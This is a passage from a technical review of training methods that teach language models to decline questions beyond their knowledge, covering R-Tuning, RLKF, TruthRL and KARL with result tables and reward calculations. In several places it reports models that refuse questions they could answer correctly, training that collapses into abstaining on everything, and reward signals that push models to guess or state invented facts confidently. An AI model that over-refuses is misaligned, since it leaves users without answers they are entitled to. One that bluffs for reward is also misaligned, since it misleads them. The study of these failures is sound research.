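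Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions by the entropy of ten replies to each and labelling the most uncertain half as unsure. The sorting needs no answer key, although the training targets still contain the correct answers. Training on these labels worked better than training on the original ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On the unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, the 13B model trained this way scored 80.9, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model that took a vote over ten replies to each test question scored 69.1. A developer can therefore do the repeated sampling during training instead of on every question a user asks.

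Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both drew ten replies per TriviaQA question from chat versions of Llama 2. They trained the model to give one of its own correct replies to known questions and a fixed refusal to unknown ones. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one of the ten replies was right, whereas Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be right. The table shows how likely each rule is to label a question as known, with a single sampled answer for comparison.

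| True chance of a right answer | One reply, right | At least one right in ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 90% |

A model trained with the lenient rule learns to answer questions it usually gets wrong, while one trained with the strict rule learns to decline many questions it gets right nine times in ten.

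Yang and colleagues compared several ways of writing the training targets, using 8,000 questions and the 13B model. "Absolute" uses the plain labels just described. "Confidence" adds a statement of the model's confidence to each known answer. "Multisample" uses all ten replies, replacing each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with nine right replies contributes nine answers and one "I don't know".

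| Method | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Here "known" means that the model answered correctly before training, so the third column measures over-refusal. The original model declined nothing and was 73.7% accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute Multisample's advantage to its finer-grained signal, but the cut-off probably matters too. A question with three correct replies in ten counts as known under Absolute, while Multisample trains the model on seven refusals and three answers. A model that learned those proportions and then gave its most likely response would decline, so Multisample's cut-off is in effect nearer 50% than 10%.

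The behaviour carried over to a set of questions drawn from real search queries, where Multisample declined 64.7% of unknown questions but also 24.4% of known ones. Ratings of helpfulness on tasks such as summarising and creative writing barely changed. A comparison model, trained on the correct answer to every question, including those it could not already answer, scored 87.7% on questions that were easy for the original model, down from 100%. Yang and colleagues suggest that training a model to state facts it has not learned teaches it to make things up.

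With the strict rule, Cheng and colleagues found that the 7B model either correctly answered a known question or declined an unknown one in up to 78.96% of test cases. That figure depends on the rule, which treats a question as unknown even if nine of the model's ten replies are right, and so counts declining it as a success. They found that fine-tuning made the model decline too many known questions, and that training on preference pairs with DPO made this less frequent. The pairs rank a right answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Xu and colleagues, whose RLKF method also uses such pairs, report that fine-tuning for honesty often generalises poorly.

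### The uncertain middle

All these methods have to give a yes-or-no label to questions the model sometimes gets right. An and colleagues argue that lucky guesses and formatting failures make many of those labels wrong, and that training on them blurs the boundary the model is meant to learn. Their method, latent-geometric denoising or GeoDe, removes the doubtful questions:

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions, mark its answers and train a probe on the activations.
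2. Apply the probe to the rest of the training questions and keep the 25% that lie farthest from the dividing surface.
3. Fine-tune the model on the correct answer where the probe predicts success, and on "I don't know" where it predicts failure.

They scored the results with An and Xu's combined F1 measure. On TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.1 with Llama 3 8B and 77.6 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for R-Tuning, which used plain "I don't know" targets in this comparison.

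Distance from the surface seems to matter. Qwen3-8B scored 73.2 when trained on the nearest quarter of the questions and 74.6 when trained on a middle quarter. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the score to 68.1, probably because too few examples were left, while keeping 75% gave 75.4. But a simpler filter came close without a probe. An and colleagues drew ten replies per question and kept only the questions with all ten right or all ten wrong. This gave 76.2, which is between the scores for the version of GeoDe whose probe reads activations after the answer (75.6) and the version that reads them after the question (77.6).

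The results are more mixed under fixed penalties. An and colleagues also tested their models on questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. The last two columns below score their results per 100 questions, using the previous section's method.

| Training data | Right | Wrong | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2 | 28.8 | 42.4 | −15.2 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 49.2 | 25.6 |
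| Question probe, all questions | 67.3 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| Question probe, farthest 25% | 51.5 | 9.2 | 42.3 | 23.9 |
| Answer probe, all questions | 54.8 | 11.9 | 42.9 | 19.1 |
| Answer probe, farthest 25% | 55.8 | 9.2 | 46.6 | 28.2 |

Removing the doubtful questions reduced errors with both probes, but with the question probe it also removed so many right answers that the model scored lower at both penalties.

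Sheng and colleagues keep the answers in the middle and give them their own label. They work with black-box models, which a developer can query but not retrain, and sort answers into "know", "unknow" and "sciolism", an old word for superficial knowledge. Each training answer gets a score of *p*, its token probability, if it is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. A confident right answer therefore scores near 1, a confident wrong one near 0, and most hesitant answers fall in between. The researchers divide the scores into ten bands and label a band "know" if more than 90% of its answers are right, "unknow" if fewer than 20% are, and "sciolism" otherwise.

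A small separate network then learns to predict the score from the question, the answer and *p*, because the score for a new question can't be calculated directly without the answer key. On Chinese medical exam questions answered by Qwen2-7B, the network reached an F1 of 0.696, averaged over the three labels, against 0.650 for cut-offs on the raw token probability. On financial questions the gap was wider, 0.687 against 0.525. The network's overall accuracy on the medical set was slightly lower (91.9% against 94.0%), because most answers belong in "know" and the network does better on the rarer labels.

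The score is flawed because, when *p* is below 0.5, it is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. If a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.4, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one scores 0.6. The tests also used only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where token probabilities are easiest to interpret.

### When the model also reads documents

A model that reads retrieved documents can answer a question if either the documents or its own parameters contain the answer, so it should decline only when neither does. Divide-Then-Align tests each source separately. The model counts as knowing the answer only if it replies correctly ten times out of ten without documents. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer. On 100 examples, its judgments matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a simple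 text search.

These two tests sort the questions into four groups, each with its own preference pairs. If either source has the answer, the correct answer ranks above "I don't know" and, where the data include them, above wrong answers. If neither does, "I don't know" ranks above everything, including the correct answer, so that training doesn't reward lucky guesses. Training combines DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and a small task of predicting the question's group.

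Before this fine-tuning, RAAT, a model whose earlier training had taught it to answer even when its documents were useless, never declined a question. Afterwards it declined 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer, and 61.7% of its refusals were justified. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. These rates imply that right answers fell from about 46% of all questions to about 42%, and wrong answers from about 54% to about 22%. The scoring counts any answer as wrong if neither source contained it, which makes the original model look somewhat worse than it was.

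Overall accuracy, which counts justified refusals as correct, was highest when the labels considered both the documents and the model's own knowledge. It was 64.1% with both, 58.9% with only the documents, and 45.8% with only the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning alone on the same preferred responses reached 52.2%. That model declined 80.7% of the questions it should have, but correctly answered only 37.4% of the answerable ones.

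#### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on questions about time

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, studied questions whose answers depend on a date. One example was who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre", whom she married later, when the correct response was "No Answer". Every question in their test set, TimeQA, comes with a document, and a question counts as unanswerable if the document supports no answer. The study therefore tests whether a model detects missing evidence more than whether it recognizes the limits of its own memory.

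One experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, compared fine-tuning on the answers with a two-stage method. The two-stage model first learned from worked reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, and then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the easier questions, it gave exactly the right response 43.4% of the time, against 40.0% for GPT-4o with the same documents and 1.8% for the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the gain over the fine-tuned model, which never saw the worked reasoning, and it failed when the first stage was left out.

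The results for abstention were much weaker. The two-stage model declined 123 of 322 unanswerable questions, but also 228 answerable ones. Only 12.4% of its training questions were unanswerable, so Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, but the model then declined every test question.

The reward helps to explain this. Leaving aside a bonus for formatting, an exactly right answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and a wrong answer or unjustified refusal earned roughly 0, with partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable and gets a share *a* of the answerable ones right. With 12.4% unanswerable, always answering earns 2 × 0.876 × *a* on average and always declining earns 0.124, so answering scores higher once *a* exceeds about 7%. With 50% unanswerable, *a* has to exceed 50%. A weak model early in training falls below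 that and learns to decline everything. A wrong answer also scored no lower than an unjustified refusal, so the reward gave the model no separate reason to avoid errors.

The model's training in abstention also failed to transfer. On 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a general reading test, the original model declined 1,266 and the fine-tuned model declined 1,052. After reinforcement learning, the model declined 11. It had also almost stopped declining answerable questions, so the training had largely removed abstention.

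### Choosing the cut-off, the sample count and the training mix

The cut-off should follow from λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. At λ = 3 it is 75%, which in practice means eight right replies in ten. The lenient rule of one right reply in ten corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.11, while requiring ten out of ten makes sense only if the penalty is extremely high. A developer who expects users to want different levels of caution can follow Cheng and colleagues, who also built a training set at each of ten cut-offs and wrote the confidence level into the prompt, so that the prompt can adjust how cautious a single model is.

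Ten samples are enough to identify questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right, but too few to sort those close to the cut-off. A question the model answers correctly 60% of the time still passes the eight-in-ten rule 17% of the time, but it passes only 4% of the time if the rule requires 23 right replies out of thirty. A developer can stop sampling a question after ten wrong replies in a row, which would happen about once in a million trials if the true rate were 75%, and use the extra samples on questions with six to nine right replies.

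Dropping the borderline questions is reasonable when the developer has no particular accuracy in mind, and filtering by ten replies is easier to set up than a probe. But a training set with only questions that got zero or ten right replies is the same whether the developer wants 60% accuracy or 95%, and the model's boundary between answering and declining falls somewhere between those two groups. A developer with a target accuracy should keep the borderline questions and either sample them more heavily or use proportional labels like Multisample's.

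The share of "I don't know" examples also needs tuning, whatever the cut-off. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and found that including more answerable questions increased the number of both right and wrong answers. Sun and colleagues found that overall accuracy was 48.2% when questions that neither source could answer made up 10% of the training data, 64.1% at 70% and 51.1% at 90%. The best share will differ between models, so a developer has to test several on a validation set with the same mix of questions that users will ask.

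## Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Fine-tuning shows a model what to write for each training question, while reinforcement learning scores the responses the model writes itself. In reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to score refusals below right answers and above wrong ones. Later papers still use RLKF as a baseline, although *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran it with DPO in place of the reward model and PPO.

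RLKF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant with PPO and a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Reusing one set of preferences for different assistants works for politeness but not for refusals, because models differ in what they know. Xu and colleagues add that a reward model trained for helpfulness treats both refusals and wrong answers as unhelpful.

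According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so, and that reinforcement learning could teach it when.

### Building the preference pairs

RLKF starts by sampling *N* responses to each training question and checking them against the correct answer. For arithmetic, a calculator supplies it. The number of right responses determines which pair goes into the training data:

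| Right responses | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All *N* | A right answer | A refusal |
| Some | A right answer | A wrong answer |
| None | A refusal | A wrong answer |

Xu and colleagues wrote some refusals themselves instead of waiting for the model to produce them, and had ChatGPT generate variations. Most of these thank the user, mention limited computational ability and recommend a calculator.

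One prompt is "Determine 3075*8611?", and the correct answer is 26,478,825. Suppose the model answers five times and is wrong every time, once with 26,378,825. The resulting pair ranks a refusal above 26,378,825. If two of the five answers had been right, the pair would have ranked the correct answer above 26,378,825. If all five had been right, it would have ranked the correct answer above a refusal.

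For questions without an answer key, RLKF uses self-consistency. It counts how many responses give the most common answer and compares that count with half the total number of responses, rounded up. With five responses, the cut-off is three. An answer ranks above a refusal if four or five responses agree, and below it if two or fewer do. If exactly three agree, the published rule produces no pair. Xu and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ignoring the answers supplied with it.

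This second rule can reward a mistake the model makes consistently. It also picks the answer for the pair at random from those sampled, so when four of five responses agree, the pair may rank the one that differs above a refusal.

### Training the reward model

The reward model and the model that answers questions both start as Llama 2 Chat 7B. Xu and colleagues first trained the reward model on general comparisons of helpfulness, and then for two passes on the new pairs, which came from 10,000 arithmetic questions and 2,000 GSM8K questions. Both stages minimise

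−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)),

where *r* is the score, *x* the question, *y*₊ the preferred response and *y*₋ the rejected one.

To continue the example with invented scores, suppose that after the first stage the reward model gives 26,378,825 a score of 1.2 and the refusal 0.4. It puts the probability that the refusal is better at σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training on this pair and thousands like it might change the scores to 0.3 for the wrong answer and 1.5 for the refusal, which would raise the probability to 77% and lower the loss to 0.26.

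To test the reward model on its own, Xu and colleagues built similar pairs from test questions, this time using the correct answers for GSM8K too. The table shows how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher, grouped by how often Llama 2 answered the question correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training pairs | Arithmetic: always right | Never right | Sometimes right | GSM8K: always right | Never right | Sometimes right |
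|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 73.9% | 49.9% | 55.5% | 95.0% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| Plus GSM8K | 60.7% | 41.5% | 50.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| Plus arithmetic | 90.3% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% | 41.6% | 71.2% |
| Plus both | 88.4% | 84.7% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 64.9% | 69.1% |

The first row supports the criticism of ordinary reward models. On GSM8K problems that Llama 2 never solved, the helpfulness model preferred a wrong answer to a refusal nearly three-quarters of the time. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias by attaching random confidence scores to otherwise identical responses. The reward models tested consistently favoured the response with the higher stated confidence, even when the response was bad. Training a model with PPO on such a reward teaches it to express more confidence.

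Adding the arithmetic pairs largely fixed the problem for arithmetic. The GSM8K pairs, which relied on self-consistency, helped little alone and made the reward model worse on arithmetic. Training on both sets raised the average on GSM8K from 51.6% to 67.1%, but the reward model also came to prefer a refusal in 29.4% of the cases where Llama 2 always answered correctly, up from 5.0%. This barely affects the average because, judging by the published figures, such cases make up fewer than a tenth of the GSM8K test pairs.

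Xu and colleagues also wanted the reward model to keep rating ordinary helpfulness accurately. On three public sets of human preferences, its rankings matched people's 66.5%, 71.0% and 63.7% of the time, which they call comparable to other open reward models. UltraRM, whose training recipe they followed, scored 71.0%, 74.0% and 73.7%, but it is almost twice as large. They do not report scores for their own reward model before the second stage, which would have shown how much training on the new pairs reduced its accuracy on helpfulness.

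### The cut-off hidden in the pairs

In the previous section, the penalty λ determined the cut-off between answering and declining. RLKF has no such setting, and a preference pair contains only a ranking, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. According to The Decoder, Schulman also raised this problem in his talk, saying that a reward model trained on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another.

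The pair rules still favour a particular threshold, which one can work out for a simple case. A reward model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to know what 3075 × 8611 is, so suppose it can't tell right products from wrong ones and gives every plausible answer the same score. Suppose too that Llama 2 has the same chance *q* on every question of this kind. Pairs of a right and a wrong answer then teach the reward model nothing. Of the remaining pairs, those that favour answering occur with probability *q*ᴺ and those that favour refusing with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The loss is lowest when

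*s*answer − *s*refusal = ln( *q*ᴺ / (1 − *q*)ᴺ ) = *N* ln( *q* / (1 − *q*) ).

This is positive when *q* exceeds one half, so the rules amount to a 50% threshold, or λ = 1. Taking more samples widens the gap between the scores without moving the threshold. A developer who wanted 90% accuracy would have to change the rules, for example by preferring a refusal whenever fewer than 90% of responses were right.

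The real reward model is more accurate than this calculation assumes. On arithmetic questions that Llama 2 sometimes got right, it picked the right answer over the wrong one 76.4% of the time. But the pairs provide little information about borderline questions. With five samples and *q* at one half, only one question in sixteen yields a pair that includes a refusal, and for the rest the reward model has to generalize from much easier and much harder questions.

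### Optimising the model

In the last step, PPO trains Llama 2 for one pass over 3,000 new arithmetic prompts and 1,000 GSM8K prompts. It maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. The second term penalises responses that have become much more likely than they originally were, and so discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

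The experiment did not reuse the reward model's questions at this stage, but this example reuses 3075 × 8611 for simplicity. If Llama 2 answers 26,378,825, it scores 0.3, and if it refuses, it scores 1.5, so PPO makes refusing more likely. With unlimited training, the odds of refusing rather than giving that wrong answer would be multiplied by e^(score gap/β). Suppose that β is 0.5 and that Llama 2, choosing between these two responses, originally refused one time in ten. The gap is 1.2, so the odds rise about elevenfold, from 1:9 to 11:9, and Llama 2 now refuses 55% of the time. A smaller β would bring this close to 100%.

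As with GRPO, this only works if the model already refuses sometimes. Llama 2 Chat refused fairly often when instructed in its system prompt to be cautious. Cheng and colleagues, who worked with the same model at about the same time, first fine-tuned it on half of their data so that it could refuse before preference training began.

### What changed after training

The table compares the trained model with an untrained Llama 2 that answers nearly everything. For GSM8K, the untrained model's figures come from a version with a probability cut-off so loose that it declined only 1.2% of the problems.

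| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, untrained | 36.1% | about 64% | about 0% | 36% |
| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% | 73% |
| TriviaQA, untrained | 58.9% | 38.8% | 2.3% | 60% |
| TriviaQA, RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 31.8% | 73% |
| GSM8K, untrained | 23.7% | 75.1% | 1.2% | 24% |
| GSM8K, RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 30% |

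On TriviaQA, RLKF more than halved the number of wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers by 8.8 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.43 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Declining questions at random would also reduce errors, so the new refusals should be judged by how many right answers they replaced. In net terms, about 7% of the new refusals on arithmetic replaced right answers, compared with 36% if the refusals had been random. The figures were 30% and 60% on TriviaQA, and 16% and 24% on GSM8K, where RLKF's refusals were only a little better targeted than random ones. The reason may be that GSM8K was the set whose training pairs relied on self-consistency, or that multi-step problems are harder for a model to judge in advance.

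Xu and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check whether training had damaged the model's general knowledge. The trained model averaged 46.2%. They report no significant loss in any subject group and attribute this to the small number of training steps. If they scored MMLU in the usual way, by taking the most probable option letter, the model had no opportunity to refuse, so the test could not detect over-refusal.

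#### Refusals by difficulty

A model whose refusals match its abilities should refuse hard questions more often than easy ones. According to Xu and colleagues, the original Llama 2 refused all types of arithmetic question at similar rates. After RLKF, it refused less often on addition, subtraction and small numbers, and much more often on multiplication and division. The next table compares the final rates with those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without RLKF training.

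| Questions | RLKF: right | Wrong | Refused | GPT-4o: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 72.8% | 22.8% | 4.4% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Subtraction | 28.3% | 14.3% | 57.4% | 93.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Division | 18.6% | 8.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Multiplication | 8.4% | 1.7% | 89.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| One or two digits | 41.2% | 10.5% | 48.3% | 94.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
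| Three to five digits | 25.7% | 12.8% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 26.3% | 0.5% |

Whether the model refused depended far more on the operation than on the size of the numbers. The model may have learned a crude rule, such as "decline multiplication", but it must also have picked out products it could manage, because it attempted about a tenth of the multiplication questions and got 83% of those right.

The model had the opposite problem with addition. It refused only 4.4% of the sums and got 22.8% wrong. These mistakes make up nearly half of its remaining errors on the arithmetic test. It seems to have learned that sums are generally safe to answer, but not which ones are too hard.

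### How RLKF compares with the alternatives

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning Llama 2 directly on the preferred responses gave higher reliability than RLKF on arithmetic. On GSM8K, however, the fine-tuned model refused almost every question and scored 20.8, against 41.5 for RLKF. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overfits and that RLKF generalises.

The arithmetic result provides little evidence about declining. Whenever at least one sampled response was right, the preferred response was one of the model's own correct answers, so fine-tuning also trained the model in arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 52.4%. It refused few questions and got only 58% of the questions it answered right, compared with 73% for RLKF.

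The GSM8K result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because it doesn't show how much of RLKF's advantage came from reinforcement learning and how much from additional data. The fine-tuned model was trained only on arithmetic questions, whereas RLKF's reward model was trained on self-consistency pairs from 2,000 GSM8K problems, and PPO used 1,000 more as prompts. Xu and colleagues call GSM8K "out-of-domain", although RLKF training used its questions without the correct answers. They left GSM8K out of fine-tuning because they had no correct answers to train on, but they could have fine-tuned a model for comparison on the preferred responses from the same pairs.

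#### Sampling and confidence scores

A developer can also estimate how likely each of Llama 2's answers is to be right, and use the estimate to decide whether to show it, without training the model further. Xu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this and counted the model calls each needed per question.

| Method | Calls | Arithmetic: right | Wrong | Reliability | GSM8K: right | Wrong | Reliability |
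|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, cut-off set on arithmetic | 1 | 37.7% | 44.6% | 52.3 | 23.7% | 75.1% | 24.9 |
| Token probability, cut-off set on GSM8K | 1 | 21.2% | 14.1% | 44.0 | 13.9% | 27.8% | 38.2 |
| P(True) | 1 | 17.6% | 28.7% | 42.5 | 19.5% | 60.7% | 35.4 |
| Agreement among five answers | 10 | 37.9% | 20.1% | 62.3 | 20.1% | 22.9% | 44.6 |
| RLKF | 1 | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.5 | 17.0% | 40.4% | 41.5 |

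RLKF has the highest reliability of the methods that need only one call, even when the probability method gets a separate cut-off for each test. Each cut-off also works badly on the other test, which is a problem for an assistant when the kind of question isn't known in advance.

Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree scored higher than RLKF on both tests. This takes ten calls because each answer needs a second call to extract the final number, although five would be enough if the numbers were easy to find automatically. The difference is large on GSM8K, where sampling answered 22.9% of the problems wrongly and RLKF 40.4%. On arithmetic, the ranking depends on how heavily the score penalizes wrong answers. RLKF gave fewer right answers but also far fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher for any fixed penalty above about 0.7 per wrong answer.

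Since RLKF uses the same kind of agreement to label its GSM8K pairs, its practical advantage there is that it samples only during training and so needs less compute to answer each question. This could matter a great deal for a service that answers millions of questions. If the questions are few and errors are serious, sampling for each question is the better choice on this evidence, and a developer can adjust its cut-off without retraining.

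#### GPT-4o

Xu and colleagues say GPT-4o is less reliable on harder tasks and cannot refuse questions beyond its knowledge. The second claim is fair, since GPT-4o got half of the multiplication questions wrong and refused none of them. But in their own results, GPT-4o was more reliable than the RLKF model on every group of questions. The gap was smallest on multiplication, where GPT-4o scored 49.8 and the RLKF model scored 47.8.

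Even that small gap depends on how the score is weighted. The headline formula weights truthfulness by the share of questions the model answers. The published RLKF scores for each operation match what the formula gives with the answer rate for the whole test, 43.8%, rather than the rate for that operation. RLKF answered 10.1% of the multiplication questions, and using that rate lowers its reliability on multiplication from 47.8 to 17.5. Using the division rate lowers its reliability on division from 50.4 to 38.4, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o.

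The RLKF model scored higher than GPT-4o on truthfulness, the share of questions without a wrong answer, over the whole test. It led on multiplication, with 98.3% against 49.8%, and on division and larger numbers, while GPT-4o led on addition, subtraction and small numbers. Under a fixed penalty, RLKF is the better choice for multiplication once λ exceeds about 0.85, but for the whole test only once λ exceeds about 8.7. So training a small model to refuse can make it safer than a much larger one on questions that are too hard for both, though it remains much less useful on other questions.

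### A learned reward or a fixed rule

When an answer key exists, a program can check each response and assign the reward directly, so a reward model seems unnecessary. Xu and colleagues included a baseline that worked this way, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They could train it only on the arithmetic prompts, because a fixed rule needs correct answers, which RLKF did not use for GSM8K.

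A fixed reward rule lets a developer choose how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used PPO on TriviaQA with a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 60%. The model abstained more as the questions became less familiar, but when abstaining also scored −3, it guessed instead. Training with a fixed rule can still be unstable, and Gao and colleagues found that it can push a model into abstaining on everything.

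A reward model is more useful when checking each response is slow or impossible. Kang and colleagues trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, but their automated fact-checker was too slow to score every response during PPO. They therefore used it to label a smaller set of responses and trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model can score tone and helpfulness as well as the decision to refuse. It can also be used without PPO. Cheng and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write ten responses to each question and used their reward model to pick the best.

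The reward model is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge, so it can misjudge responses to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues showed that these errors depend on its training data. When the unfamiliar examples in that data were all correct responses, the reward model gave unfamiliar responses high scores whether or not they were true, and when the examples were all false, it gave low scores. Overestimates do the most harm, because PPO then rewards invented facts.

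To fix this, they trained the reward model on responses sampled from the same model it was built from. The two models then lack the same knowledge, so the examples that are unfamiliar to the reward model are mostly wrong, and training on them makes it cautious. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in the biographies were true, compared with 53% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%.

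RLKF has the same safeguard, since its sampled answers come from Llama 2 Chat 7B and its reward model starts from the same weights. But the reward model preferred refusing some GSM8K problems that Llama 2 always solved, which suggests that this caution can also produce over-refusal. The safeguard also weakens during training, because RLKF samples its answers only once, before PPO begins. Gao and colleagues point out that labels made in advance don't keep up as training changes what the model can do. A fixed rule avoids this problem by checking each new response against the answer key.

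## Rewarding correct answers and abstentions directly

A developer who has an answer key can check each response against it during training instead of using a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they often run it with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. The standard reward is higher for a correct answer than for anything else. Because an abstention gets the same reward as an error, the model learns to guess, for the same reason that right-or-wrong tests favour guessing.

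### Three values instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third value to the reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a group of responses to a question contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the model learns nothing from the two-valued reward, but the three-valued reward makes it more likely to abstain on that question.

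Wei and colleagues trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions for models that read retrieved documents. The table shows results averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, with documents supplied.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
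| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 1.6 |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model but fewer than GRPO with the two-valued reward. The second comparison is fairer because the two models differ only in their reward. Per 100 questions, TruthRL gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the two-valued reward, which is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right one does good. Without documents, TruthRL got 31.0% of questions right and 20.5% wrong, while the untrained model got 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong.

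The training also carried over to school maths problems, where TruthRL answered 84.6% correctly and declined 2.7%. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them.

Wei and colleagues tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that zero works best. But they judged the models by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which is the score at λ = 1, and an abstention reward of zero corresponds to that same penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of −0.5 favors answering when the chance of being right is above 25%, and a reward of 0.5 raises that threshold to 75%. These thresholds correspond to λ = 1/3 and λ = 3. The next table scores all three models on CRAG at each penalty.

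| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

At λ = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores highest, so a developer whose users need 75% accuracy should not set that reward to zero.

Wei and colleagues also tried an extra reward for abstaining on questions the model didn't know. They sampled 256 responses per question before training and marked a question as unknown if every response was wrong. Adding this reward to the ternary reward lowered the score on CRAG (right minus wrong answers) from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect the labels went out of date as the model improved.

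### How a model learns to abstain on everything

The ternary reward can also fail early in training. Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in each group then earned the same reward, so training stopped. With larger batches, the model also lost accuracy early on, but less severely.

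Part of the explanation is that abstaining on every question earns a higher reward than the model's initial behavior. The untrained Llama got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong, for an average reward of −0.166, while a model that always abstains earns 0. Answering selectively would earn more, but the model first has to learn which questions to answer.

GRPO strengthens the pull towards abstention. Gao and colleagues found that when a group mixes abstentions with answers, the answers are usually all wrong. In a group with one abstention rewarded 0 and seven wrong answers rewarded −1, the average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. These advantages are the same for any abstention reward higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Because the model uses the same weights for every question,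 a large push towards "I don't know" on hard questions also makes it abstain on easier ones.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, decides how to treat an abstention by looking at the rest of its group:

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answers | none | +1 | −1 |

This estimate of what the model knows stays up to date, because each new group of responses provides a new one. It is also lenient, like Yang and colleagues' rule that one right reply in ten makes a question known. Suppose a group has eight responses and seven of them are answers, each with probability *q* of being right. If the eighth is an abstention, it earns +1 when the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise. If it is an answer, it earns +1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, answering pays better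 when

*q* > (1 − *q*)⁷,

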